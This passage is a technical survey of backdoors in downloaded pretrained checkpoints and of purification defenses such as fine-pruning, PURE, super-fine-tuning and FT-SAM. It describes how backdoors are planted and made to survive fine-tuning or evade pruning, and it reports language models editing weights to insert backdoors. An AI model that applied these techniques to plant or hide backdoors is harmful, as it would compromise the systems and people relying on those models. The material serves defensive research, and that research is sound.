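# Purifying suspect pretrained checkpoints before downstream use

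## What a suspect checkpoint is and how cleaning it is measured

A checkpoint is a file that stores a trained neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most people who build a classifier or a chatbot download someone else's checkpoint from a public site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload one, and adapt it to their own task. A checkpoint is suspect when the user has no good reason to trust whoever made or republished it.

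The particular concern is a backdoor, a behavior planted in the weights that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare word or a small white square in the corner of a picture. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Purification means changing the weights to disable the backdoor while preserving normal performance.

### How a backdoor reaches the user's own model

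The expensive step is pretraining. A developer trains a network on a very large general dataset, often without human labels; OpenAI's CLIP, for instance, learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. The useful product is an encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers (a vector, or representation) in such a way that similar inputs get similar vectors. The user then puts a small classifier head on top, which turns the vector into a label, and trains on a modest set of labeled examples. This second step is fine-tuning. Sometimes only the head changes, sometimes the encoder's weights move too. Either way the finished model computes

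label = head(encoder(input))

and the head has nothing to go on but the vector. Suppose the encoder gives any picture with a white square almost the same vector as a stop sign. A user who trains a traffic-sign classifier on it, with perfectly clean data, will get a head that labels such pictures "stop sign".

One might hope that fine-tuning washes the backdoor out. It sometimes does, and according to Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Dormant Backdoor*, researchers widely regard fine-tuning on clean data as a defense. But Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, showed that an attacker can prepare language-model weights whose backdoor survives it. Their triggers were odd tokens such as "cf" and "mb". Such tokens hardly ever occur in the user's training data, so fine-tuning barely touches the weights that represent them. (Some backdoors even lie dormant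 in the released checkpoint and wake up during fine-tuning.)

Getting such weights to users is not hard either. Kurita and colleagues suggest that an attacker could pretend to run a mirror of a standard model, or offer a version specialized for some domain.

### Three ways to plant it

The oldest way to compromise a checkpoint is to poison its training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces this attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The network learned to assign images with the patch to that class. An attacker with no access to the training run can leave poisoned examples on the internet for a developer to collect, and one who controls the checkpoint can train it on poisoned data directly.

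The attacker's backdoor has to survive further training by the user, on data the attacker has not seen. Kurita and colleagues tested this by poisoning a model with one set of film reviews and then fine-tuning it on another. With plain poisoning, the trigger made the model classify only 14.5% of negative reviews as positive. They then added a penalty that applies whenever the poisoning and the fine-tuning would push the weights in opposite directions, because each step of fine-tuning would then undo some of the backdoor. With the penalty, the trigger worked on 99.8% of negative reviews, and accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92.7%, compared with 92.9% for an unattacked model.

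A second route skips the labels and ties the trigger to a representation. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, start from a clean image encoder, a pile of unlabeled images and a single reference picture of the target class, for example a truck. They then train the encoder toward three goals at once:

- images with the trigger should get nearly the same vector as the reference picture;
- the reference picture should keep the vector that the clean encoder gave it;
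- clean images should keep their old vectors too.

Meeting the third goal hides the attack. In one test, a classifier built on the resulting encoder labeled 99.73% of triggered images "truck", compared with 10.38% for a classifier built on the clean encoder. Their accuracy on clean images was nearly the same, at 76.18% and 76.14% respectively. Without the second goal, the attack's success rate fell to 59.15%.

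Unlike BadEncoder, the NeuBA attack in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) needs no target class. It ties each trigger to an arbitrary vector fixed in advance, which makes it a task-agnostic backdoor, meaning it passes to any classification task that someone builds on the encoder. The attacker cannot know which label the user's head will attach to each vector, and the label changes with the head's random starting weights. NeuBA therefore plants six triggers with vectors far apart, in the hope that at least one lands on each label. On film reviews with the language model BERT, the best triggers forced "negative" 100% of the time and "positive" 93%. Those are the best results over several fine-tuning runs, so a typical trigger in a typical run does somewhat worse. A task with more classes than triggers would also leave some classes out of reach.

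The third route involves no training. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin edit the weights by hand. They look for neurons that can be removed without reducing accuracy, adjust the weights leading into them until they respond almost only to the trigger, and then strengthen their connection to the target class. Across four datasets, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time and accuracy fell by around three points or less. *BadEdit* (2024) used techniques meant for correcting a model's facts to plant a backdoor in large language models, with 15 samples and in 120 seconds.

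Editing weights to plant a backdoor no longer requires expertise. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave general-purpose language models the weights of three small classifiers and a plain-English description of the backdoor to add. The models had no task data and could not run the classifiers or compute gradients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three classifiers. It changed six weights in the simplest, a handwritten-digit recognizer, and 0.02% of the roughly half a billion weights in a news classifier. The edited news classifier assigned the label "Sports" to every test article that had the word "flag" appended, while its accuracy fell from 94.79% to 94.50%. The other four language models succeeded on the digit recognizer but not on all three classifiers.

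This matters for defense because many methods look for the traces that poisoned training leaves behind, and a hand-edited model need not have them.

All three routes put the malicious behavior in the weights, which is a different problem from malware in a model file. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned about 3.27 million public repositories and found five models with malicious instructions in the chat template (the small program that formats each prompt). Two of them also had a Windows trojan appended after the last weight. Düzgün's tool rebuilds a clean file without changing the weights, so it removes the trojan but would not remove a backdoor.

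### Who does the cleaning, and with what

The defender is usually the downstream user. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a user with few resources, who has the encoder and a training set and must suspect both. This user has plenty of time, but no separate clean examples and too little memory to compute gradients through the whole encoder. Many other defenses require auxiliary data (a small set of examples known to be clean) or a trusted reference, such as the original release of a model whose modified version is under suspicion. A user with a trusted copy may still need the suspect version, usually because it has had extra training that the user wants to keep.

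The defender could also be a platform that hosts models. It holds the weights of every upload and presumably has more computing power than most users, but it doesn't know what task each encoder will serve, so it has no finished classifier to test. False positives are also a problem at this scale. Across 3.27 million repositories, a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would flag more than 32,000 of them.

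Neither kind of defender knows the trigger or the target class, or even whether there is a backdoor at all. What they can do about it comes in three forms, which are easy to run together:

- Detecting means deciding whether a checkpoint contains a backdoor. The output is a verdict, and the weights stay as they are.
- Reconstructing means searching for the trigger itself, usually by optimizing a small change to the input until it behaves like one (trigger inversion). The output is a candidate trigger, which can support a verdict or help with a repair.
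- Removing means changing the weights. This is purification proper.

A user can purify every downloaded checkpoint as a precaution, although NIST describes removal as a step taken after a detector has found a backdoor. Purifying everything is the only option left if a backdoor is undetectable, as some cryptographic constructions are. However, clean models are then purified too and may lose accuracy.

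### Measuring the result

Write F(x) for the label the model gives to input x, T(x) for the same input with the trigger added, y for the true label and t for the attacker's target class. With # meaning "the number of test inputs for which", the three measures are:

- Clean accuracy = #(F(x) = y) / #(all inputs)
- Attack success rate (ASR) = #(F(T(x)) = t) / #(all inputs)
- Flip rate = #(y ≠ t and F(x) ≠ t and F(T(x)) = t) / #(y ≠ t)

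The last two follow *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026). The flip rate is stricter because it counts an attack as successful only when the input does not belong to the target class and adding the trigger changes the model's prediction from another class to the target class.

In a hypothetical example with a test set of 1,000 tissue images, the attacker wants the model to classify tumors as healthy, so the target class is "no tumor".

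| True class | Images | Labeled "no tumor" without trigger | Labeled "no tumor" with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tumor (target) | 700 | 690 | 690 |
| Tumor | 300 | 30 | 60 |

Clean accuracy is (690 + 270) / 1,000, or 96%. The ordinary ASR is (690 + 60) / 1,000, or 75%, but 690 of those 750 successes are images of healthy tissue that the model correctly called healthy. Some papers count only the tumor images, which gives an ASR of 60 / 300, or 20%. The model already got 30 tumor images wrong without the trigger. Assuming they stay wrong, the trigger changed the answer for the other 30 of those 60, so the flip rate is 30 / 300, or 10%. If the trigger did nothing, the ordinary ASR would still be 72%.

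The two measures can differ just as much in real results. Jin and colleagues tested an older attack called Latent Backdoor on a tumor-detection dataset with "no tumor" as the target. The ordinary ASR was 57.02%, but the flip rate was 1.89%. However, the flip rate's maximum can be below 100%. In the invented example, even a perfect trigger could not score above 90%, because 30 tumor images were already in the wrong class before the attacker did anything.

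Published ASRs are therefore not always comparable. Jia and colleagues count all test images, while Kurita and colleagues and Wang and colleagues exclude inputs that belong to the target class. Under either definition, it helps to know what a clean model scores on the same triggered inputs. On a dataset of house numbers, Jia and colleagues found that classifiers built on clean encoders had ASRs of 37.53% and 46.11% because the target, the digit one, was the most common class. A defense that lowers the ASR to 40% there may have removed the backdoor's entire effect. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) makes this comparison standard by computing both ASR and clean accuracy for the backdoored model and a matching clean one. Wang and colleagues also count how often untriggered inputs from other classes are classified as the target, since a model that has drifted toward predicting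 "Sports" in general would also have a high ASR.

Models that generate text may have no target class. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) defines ASR as the share of triggered prompts for which the model produces the output the attacker specified for that prompt.

A low ASR doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone, even when compared with the right baseline. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) trained backdoored image classifiers on triggered images with the correct labels until the ASR was low. Optimizing a triggered image until the model assigned it to the target class still took fewer steps than on a clean model. An attacker who keeps a copy of the weights can search offline for the one working input they need.

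Any purification method can be judged by four questions. How far does the ASR fall, relative to a clean model's? How much clean accuracy does the model lose? What does the defender need, such as clean data, a trusted reference, or enough compute to retrain the whole network? How well does the method still work against an attacker who knows it and builds the backdoor to survive it?

The middle two measures are needed alongside the first because a low ASR is easy to get if nothing else matters. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* points out that fine-tuning always succeeds if it goes on long enough, since it eventually amounts to retraining the model. But a user with the resources to do that would have had little need to download a pretrained checkpoint.

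The question about the adaptive attacker is the hardest to settle by experiment, because a test covers only the attacks that someone thought to try. Hong and colleagues, for example, knew that users fine-tune, so they set the biases of their altered neurons to keep activations close to zero on clean inputs. Training on clean data then produces almost no gradient for the weights behind the backdoor, so fine-tuning barely changes them. Hong and colleagues argue that no complete defense against handcrafted backdoors will exist, because the attacker can always adapt in this way. They would prefer that whoever trains a model supply a cryptographic proof that the training was honest, which most checkpoints available today lack.

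## Fine-pruning: removing the neurons that clean data leaves idle

Gu and colleagues, who devised the patch attack of 2017, noticed that images with the trigger activated neurons that were nearly inactive on ordinary images. Research on purification starts from this observation. A large network usually has more neurons than its task needs, and the poisoned training had apparently used some of the spare ones for the backdoor. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, saw the same pattern in a face recognizer and a speech recognizer and based a defense on it. The defense deletes the neurons that clean data leaves idle, then trains the rest a little more.

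Fine-pruning is designed for a defender who has paid someone else to train a classifier and doesn't trust the result. She has a clean validation set that the trainer has never seen, and enough computing power to fine-tune the network but not to train it from scratch. Someone who downloads a finished classifier and has some clean labeled data is in much the same position. The attacker may poison the data, change the training procedure or set weights by hand.

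### The procedure

1. The defender runs the clean data through the network and records the average activation (the output) of every neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. She removes the neuron with the lowest average and measures the accuracy again.
3. She goes on removing neurons, from the least active upward, until accuracy drops below a threshold that she fixed in advance.
4. She fine-tunes what is left on clean data, at a lower learning rate than the original training used.

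A "neuron" in a convolutional network is a filter, a small pattern detector that slides over the whole input. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because later layers encode features more sparsely, so removing a filter there changes the network's behavior more.

Pruning goes through roughly three phases. The defender first removes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, and nothing changes. She then removes neurons that respond to the trigger but not to clean data, so the ASR falls while accuracy holds. Finally she reaches neurons that respond to clean data, accuracy drops, and she stops. She has no triggered inputs to test with, so she can't tell when the second phase begins or ends. She can only prune as far as her accuracy threshold allows and hope that this is far enough. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues attacked, the ASR collapsed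 only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone.

### Why neither step is enough alone

Clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place because training only changes weights that affect the output on the training data. Take a neuron with the usual ReLU activation, which outputs

a = max(0, w·x + b)

where x is the neuron's input, w its weights and b its bias. If w·x + b is negative, the output is zero, and a tiny change in w leaves it at zero. The gradient for w is therefore zero. The weights that lead out of the neuron get no gradient either, since the network multiplies them by a. A neuron that is silent on every clean example thus keeps all its weights through any amount of clean fine-tuning, and it still responds to the trigger afterwards. In practice backdoor neurons are only nearly silent, so they do move, but slowly.

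Pruning alone has a different weakness, which Liu and colleagues exposed by attacking their own method. Their pruning-aware attack confines the clean and backdoor behavior to the same small set of neurons and leaves the idle ones in place as decoys. The defender prunes the decoys and wrongly believes the network is safe. Further pruning destroys the network along with the backdoor. On the face recognizer, clean accuracy was already below 23% when the ASR fell. On the speech recognizer, pruning to an ASR of 13% reduced accuracy by 4% for the ordinary backdoor and by 55% for the pruning-aware attack.

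However, the pruning-aware attack puts the backdoor in neurons that clean data activates. These neurons receive gradients during fine-tuning on clean data, so fine-tuning changes them. The attacker could avoid this by using idle neurons, but pruning would then remove the backdoor. Fine-pruning combines pruning and fine-tuning in the hope that the attacker can't evade both.

### The 2018 results

Liu and colleagues tested this on three attacks from earlier work. In the first, a particular pair of sunglasses makes a face recognizer identify the wearer as someone the attacker chose. In the second, a noise pattern makes a spoken-digit recognizer output the next digit up. The third uses a Post-it note on a traffic sign, and any wrong answer counts as a success. The table gives the ASR for each network, with clean accuracy in brackets.

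| Network | Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Ordinary | 100% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) |
| Face | Pruning-aware | 99.8% (97.4%) | 0% (97.8%) | 0% (97.7%) |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% (99.0%) | 43.5% (99.0%) | 2.0% (98.8%) |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0% (98.8%) | 52.0% (98.8%) | 0% (98.6%) |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% (84.9%) | 92.1% (85.7%) | 28.8% (87.3%) |
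| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% (82.0%) | 41.9% (87.2%) | 36.6% (87.4%) |

The face recognizer provides no evidence for pruning, because fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor. The speech recognizer provides the best evidence for combining the two. Its attack success rate was 43.5% after fine-tuning alone and 2% after fine-pruning, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

For traffic signs, the ASR was still 29% after the defense, down from 99%. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker who accepts any error has an easier task, and they define the ASR differently here, as one minus the ratio of accuracy with the trigger to accuracy without it. With a clean accuracy of 87.3%, an ASR of 28.8% means that the network correctly read about 62% of the signs with a Post-it, up from less than 1% before the defense. This is a large improvement, but the accuracy is still too low for safe driving.

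Fine-pruning raised clean accuracy on traffic signs from 84.9% to 87.3%, but the gain may have come from further training rather than from removing a backdoor. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, ran the same defenses on backdoored image classifiers and on near-identical ones without a backdoor. When the training recipe never lowered the learning rate, which left the networks under-trained, fine-pruning raised the accuracy of the classifiers without a backdoor too, by 1.68 points. When the recipe did lower it, fine-pruning reduced their accuracy by 0.86 points. The gain in these classifiers therefore came from finishing their training.

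For a user who purifies every download as a precaution, the main concern is how much performance clean models lose, which depends heavily on how much clean data she has. Xu and colleagues measured a loss of 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and 0.28 points when she had all of it.

### The choice of defense as a game

The defender doesn't know which attack she faces, and the attacker may know which defense she will use. Liu and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum game in which the defender's payoff is clean accuracy minus ASR. For the speech recognizer the payoffs are:

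| Defender's choice | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.990 − 0.435 = 0.555 | 0.988 − 0.520 = 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.988 − 0.020 = 0.968 | 0.986 − 0.000 = 0.986 |

Fine-pruning has the higher payoff in both columns, so the defender should choose it whatever she believes about the attacker. In the worst case for each defense, she gets 0.968 with fine-pruning and 0.468 with fine-tuning. Subtracting ASR from accuracy gives a point of each equal weight, which is arbitrary but hardly affects the choice here. Compared with fine-tuning, fine-pruning lowers accuracy by 0.2 points and ASR by at least 41.5 points, so the defender would have to value a point of accuracy more than 200 times as much as a point of ASR to prefer fine-tuning.

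The speech results in this matrix don't fit one step in Liu and colleagues' argument, that an attacker who expects fine-tuning does best with the ordinary attack. The pruning-aware attack leaves the fine-tuning defender with 0.468, compared with 0.555 under the ordinary attack. Their claim does hold for traffic signs, where the same calculation gives the fine-tuning defender −0.064 under the ordinary attack and 0.453 under the pruning-aware one. Fine-pruning is still the better choice there, at 0.585 and 0.508 respectively.

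A bigger gap is that the matrix has no third column for an attacker who expects the whole procedure. Both of its attacks either predate fine-pruning or target only its first half. Liu and colleagues say that an attacker who expected both halves would need starting weights from which clean fine-tuning settles into a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. They had no proof that such weights don't exist. To strengthen the defense, they suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise must erase any backdoor, but at that point the defender is training from scratch. All three of their networks were convolutional with ReLU activations, and they did not assume that the defense would work on other kinds.

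The fine-tuning runs were at least quick, converging within minutes on high-end graphics cards, whereas training a network like the paper's speech recognizer from scratch can take days.

### Backdoors in busy neurons

Hong and colleagues nearly filled in the third column in 2021. When they edited weights by hand, they avoided filters with low activations on clean inputs, because fine-pruning deletes those, and they also made their changes harder for fine-tuning to undo. They then applied fine-pruning with Liu and colleagues' settings, allowing up to a 5% loss of accuracy. The attack success rate stayed at 89% or more on house numbers and at 81% or more on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes.

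Handcrafted backdoors did not consistently survive fine-pruning better than ordinary poisoned ones in the same test. On house numbers, the poisoned models had lower ASRs than the handcrafted ones after fine-pruning, at 69% and 80%. On CIFAR-10, they had higher ASRs, at 93% to 98%. Nobody had designed the poisoned backdoors to avoid idle filters, so their survival is stronger evidence against the idle-neuron assumption than a clever attacker's success would be.

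Results for ordinary poisoning have stayed this uneven. On BackdoorBench, a public test suite, Xu and colleagues found that fine-pruning reduced the ASR of the 2017 patch attack to 5% or less in all 11 runs. Against four other attacks, including one that blends a pattern over the whole picture, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a related method called NAD achieved this in a combined 1 of 69 cases. Even success against the patch depends on how the attacker trained the network, which the defender can't control. The three methods succeeded in 33 of 33 cases when the attacker lowered the learning rate during training, as is usual, but in only 15 of 33 when the rate never came down.

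One reason for the failures is that a backdoor may not need spare neurons. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger to some training examples of the target class and leaves their labels correct. The network then learns the trigger with the same neurons it uses for normal examples of that class, so no separate backdoor neurons sit idle on clean data. In tests on spiking neural networks, which compute with timed pulses, pruning until accuracy had fallen by four points mostly left the ASR unchanged. The tests omitted the fine-tuning step, so they evaluate the assumption about idle neurons more than the full defense.

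Fine-pruning also gives mixed results on newer kinds of network. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DF-LoGiT*, edited a backdoor directly into vision transformers, and it withstood fine-pruning. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, adapted fine-pruning to two models that caption images. Against the patch attack, it left an ASR of 0.59% on LLaVA-1.5 and 96.88% on Qwen3-VL. Against an attack that slightly warps the image, it left 52.34% on LLaVA-1.5 and 1.17% on Qwen3-VL. Fine-pruning was a comparison for their own method and may have been tuned poorly, but poor tuning alone is unlikely to explain this reversal. A user who doesn't know the attack therefore can't tell which result to expect.

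Some attackers still use idle neurons. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) plants a backdoor for AI agents in neurons that have little effect on benign predictions. These neurons are candidates for pruning, but it is an open question whether a particular pruning rule would remove the backdoor.

### From neurons to attention heads: PURE

Fine-pruning does poorly on the language encoder BERT, but a later method for BERT builds on the same idea. BERT has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers, which are unrelated to the classifier head. For each token in a text, an attention head computes weights over all the tokens. These weights add up to 1 and determine how much each token contributes to the result. The weights that matter for classification are those computed for a special token at the start of the text, whose vector the classifier reads.

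Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models via Head Pruning*, built on an earlier finding that a trigger word can seize nearly all of that attention. In their own trial with film reviews, the trigger "bb" drew more than 90% of it in five of the last layer's twelve heads. They then looked for the attention equivalent of an idle neuron. Their measure is the variance of a head's weights a₁, …, aₙ over a text of n tokens:

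variance = Σ (aⱼ − 1/n)² / (n − 1)

The score is 0 when attention is even and 1/n when a single token gets all of it. With 256 tokens, the maximum is about 0.0039. An idle head spreads its attention almost evenly unless the text contains a trigger. One of the five heads, for example, scored below 0.0005 on clean texts and above 0.0035 on texts with triggers.

The PURE method first fine-tunes the suspect model and removes heads one at a time, lowest variance first, until validation accuracy falls below 85%. It then removes the same heads from the original downloaded checkpoint and fine-tunes the pruned model.

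Pruning misses some heads because they are active on clean data as well as sensitive to the trigger, a problem already known in 2018. One head attended mostly to the word "bad" in a clean review, but to the trigger "bb" when that was present. PURE therefore adds a penalty during the final fine-tuning, which Zhao and colleagues call attention normalization. The penalty is proportional to √(Σ aⱼ²), where aⱼ is the attention given to token j. This is smallest, at 1/√n, when attention is spread evenly over n tokens, and rises to 1 when it all goes to one token. The penalty thus discourages every remaining head from concentrating its attention on a single word. Layers with more low-variance heads get a heavier penalty.

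The next table shows how often a trigger word made BERT classify a negative review as positive. The attacker and the user trained on different sets of reviews in the first three rows and on the same set in the last. Layerwise poisoning embeds the backdoor in all the hidden layers so that it survives fine-tuning better.

| Attack | Plain fine-tuning | Pruning only | Normalization only | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
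| Ordinary poisoning | 83.2% | 34.9% | 9.7% | 9.5% |
| Kurita and colleagues' attack | 97.4% | 57.5% | 11.4% | 11.9% |
| Layerwise poisoning | 98.3% | 21.1% | 83.6% | 14.6% |
| Layerwise poisoning, same data | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 71.1% |

Accuracy on clean reviews fell by one to two points, from around 92.5% to around 91% in the first three rows. A model with 91% accuracy misclassifies roughly 9% of reviews anyway, so 9.5% is about as low as the measure can go, and PURE removed practically the whole effect of ordinary poisoning.

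The middle columns give weaker support to the idle-head idea. For the first two attacks, the penalty accounted for nearly all of the effect, and pruning added no measurable benefit. Pruning alone was also erratic. Its 34.9% is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 35 points, so it removed the right heads in some runs but not in others. Adding pruning to the penalty was worthwhile only against layerwise poisoning. When the attacker also knew the user's data, the trigger still worked on 71% of negative reviews after both defenses were applied.

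PURE is weaker when the trigger is a property of the whole sentence, such as a grammatical pattern or a writing style. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* that these triggers have no single word for attention to concentrate on, so the affected heads don't stand out. They also tested PURE and fine-pruning on Llama2-7B, a much larger language model, with five attacks on each of two tasks. PURE left ASRs of 28% to 47%, and fine-pruning left 32% to 58%.

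A better rule for choosing which heads to prune might help. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) tested six rules on BERT. With a grammatical trigger, the pruned models still classified 31.7% to 37.5% of negative reviews as positive, compared with 34.5% for PURE and 41.7% for plain fine-tuning. With text rewritten in a different style, the range was 28.1% to 33.0%, compared with 29.5% for PURE. One of the six rules removes heads at random, and it was only a few points behind the best. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without pruning gave 33.4% with the grammatical trigger and 28.2% with the style trigger. Some of the remaining errors aren't caused by the backdoor, because rewriting a review can blur its meaning, and Zhao and colleagues found that clean models also misread many of these texts.

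## Fine-tuning at high learning rates and fine-tuning with restraint

If raising the learning rate works about as well as pruning attention heads, the pruning may be unnecessary. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) argues that fine-tuning alone removes backdoors from image classifiers if the learning rate is high enough. *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) gives seemingly opposite advice, recommending a low learning rate, few epochs (passes through the training data) and little freedom to change the model. Both papers report attack success rates falling from above 90% to around 10%. However, they defend against different attacks, and a user who follows the wrong advice may keep an old backdoor or train in a new one.

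### Super-fine-tuning

Each training step changes the weights according to

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The gradient is the direction in which the error on the current examples rises fastest, and the learning rate η scales the step. Sha and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored classifiers at several learning rates. At 0.0001, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed high through 100 epochs. At 0.001 it fell gradually, and at 0.1 it fell sharply within one epoch. The large steps also reduced clean accuracy, while the small steps preserved it.

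Super-fine-tuning alternates between the two. It has a base rate of 0.0003 and works in two phases:

1. For about ten epochs, the rate climbs in a straight line from the base to 0.1, returns to the base and starts climbing again. Steps near the peak, which is over 300 times the base, make the model forget the trigger. Steps near the base restore its accuracy.
2. For the remaining epochs, the rate keeps oscillating, but the peak is only 0.001. Sha and colleagues added this phase to limit overfitting.

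They tested three situations and updated all the model's weights in each. In the first, the user puts a new classifier head on a downloaded encoder. In the second, the user downloads a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, replaces its last layer and trains it on another task, such as CIFAR-10. In the third, which they call standalone, the user wants the classifier for its original task and fine-tunes it only to remove a possible backdoor. The table gives one ASR result from each.

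| Situation | Attack | No defense | Ordinary fine-tuning | Super-fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New head on an encoder | BadEncoder | 99.8% | 12.7% after 1 epoch | Not needed |
| Classifier moved to CIFAR-10 | Patch | 94.5% | 22.1% after 100 epochs | 9.6% within 3 epochs |
| Standalone CIFAR-10 classifier | Blended pattern | 99.7% | 97.8% after 100 epochs | 8.2% |

Clean accuracy after super-fine-tuning was about 94% in the last two rows.

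BadEncoder's ASR was 99.8% when the user trained only the head and left the encoder frozen. One epoch of whole-model training, which took about 15 seconds of GPU time, brought it close to the 10.38% that Jia and colleagues had measured for a classifier built on a clean encoder. Many users would fine-tune the encoder anyway, so the defense adds no work for them. But BadEncoder is an easy test of the defense, because its designers assumed that users would freeze the encoder. In another of Sha and colleagues' tests, with a different pair of datasets, its ASR was 0.2% even with the encoder frozen, so there was no working backdoor to remove. Newer attacks on encoders, such as the one in Jin and colleagues' *Poison-then-Hide*, are designed for users who fine-tune.

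The standalone result is more impressive, because ordinary fine-tuning had almost no effect there. However, Sha and colleagues assumed that the defender had a clean version of the entire original training set, which would be enough to train a new classifier instead. Super-fine-tuning still worked in most cases with 20% of the data, but with 10% it left an ASR of 95.4% for the blended pattern on CIFAR-10. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 removed almost all the backdoors even with 10% of the data, but clean accuracy in the blended CIFAR-10 test dropped from 91.9% to 88.1%.

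The defender can't tell from clean data which peak learning rate she needs, just as she can't tell how much to prune. Sha and colleagues recommend 0.1 for users with plenty of clean data and 0.3 for the rest. This advice is sensible, but it is based on five attacks, all with a poisoning rate of 10%, and fine-tuning is less reliable when the attacker has poisoned less of the data.

Sha and colleagues also checked whether super-fine-tuning makes it easier for an attacker to work out if a particular picture was in the training set, since training hard on the original data might make a model memorize it. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with the patch backdoor, the attacker's guesses became less accurate, falling from 61.8% correct before super-fine-tuning to 56.9% afterwards.

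### Why ordinary fine-tuning barely moves the weights

Sha and colleagues found experimentally that large steps erase triggers but offered little explanation. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, examined what happens inside a classifier when small steps fail. The attacker had blended a pattern into 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. When the researchers fine-tuned the classifier for 100 epochs on 5% of the clean data, the attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%.

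Most of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer had changed very little. The classifier already fitted the clean images well, so there was hardly any error left to correct and the gradients were tiny. The gradients were also no larger for the neurons that responded most to the trigger than for the others. This may explain the order of results in Sha and colleagues' table. A new task produces large errors at first, so ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights much further than it does when a standalone classifier is fine-tuned on its own training data.

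One remedy for a tiny gradient is to multiply it by a larger η, as super-fine-tuning does. Zhu, Wei and colleagues instead measure the gradient at a nearby point where the classifier performs worse. Their method, FT-SAM, adapts an existing technique called sharpness-aware minimization. Write L for the error on clean data, w for the weights and ε for a small change to them. FT-SAM looks for weights that minimize

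the maximum of L(w + ε), over all ε with √Σ(εᵢ / wᵢ)² ≤ ρ

In words, the error should stay low even after the worst small change to the weights, where ρ limits the size of the change. The division by wᵢ lets large weights change more than small ones. Each training step has two parts. The defender first estimates the worst change from the current gradient g:

εᵢ = ρ wᵢ² gᵢ / √Σ(wⱼ² gⱼ²)

She then computes a new gradient at w + ε and uses it to update the original w. The formula for ε squares the weight, so with the same gradient, ε is 16 times as large for a weight of 2 as for a weight of 0.5. This targets the backdoor because the neurons that respond most to triggers tend to have large weights. In Zhu, Wei and colleagues' measurements, the new gradients were largest for those neurons, and their weights shrank.

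The next table gives average ASRs when the defender has 5% of the clean data, with clean accuracy in brackets. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photos in 200 classes.

| Dataset | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten attacks | 95.7% (91.2%) | 38.8% (91.8%) | 21.7% (92.1%) | 2.5% (92.1%) |
| Tiny ImageNet, eight attacks | 89.6% (56.4%) | 41.8% (55.8%) | 21.0% (48.2%) | 1.2% (52.2%) |

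The average for fine-tuning combines very different results. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 1.7% for the simple patch and 1.3% for an attack that warps the image, but more than 80% for the blended pattern and two other subtle triggers. FT-SAM left less than 5% for all ten attacks, even with 1% of the clean data (500 images). At its usual peak learning rate, Sha and colleagues' method failed against the blended pattern with ten times as many images, but this comparison is rough because the two papers trained their classifiers differently.

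FT-SAM loses accuracy on harder tasks. The drop was about four points on Tiny ImageNet, compared with less than one for ordinary fine-tuning. The defender also has to choose ρ without seeing the trigger. Zhu, Wei and colleagues used 2 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for Tiny ImageNet, and found that smaller values sometimes left a backdoor behind. None of the ten attacks they tested was designed to evade FT-SAM. An attacker who edits weights by hand could try to build a backdoor from neurons with ordinary-sized weights, which FT-SAM would target less accurately.

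### Moderate-fitting

Zhu, Qin and colleagues begin with a clean pretrained language model and a labeled dataset that an attacker has poisoned and released on a public site.

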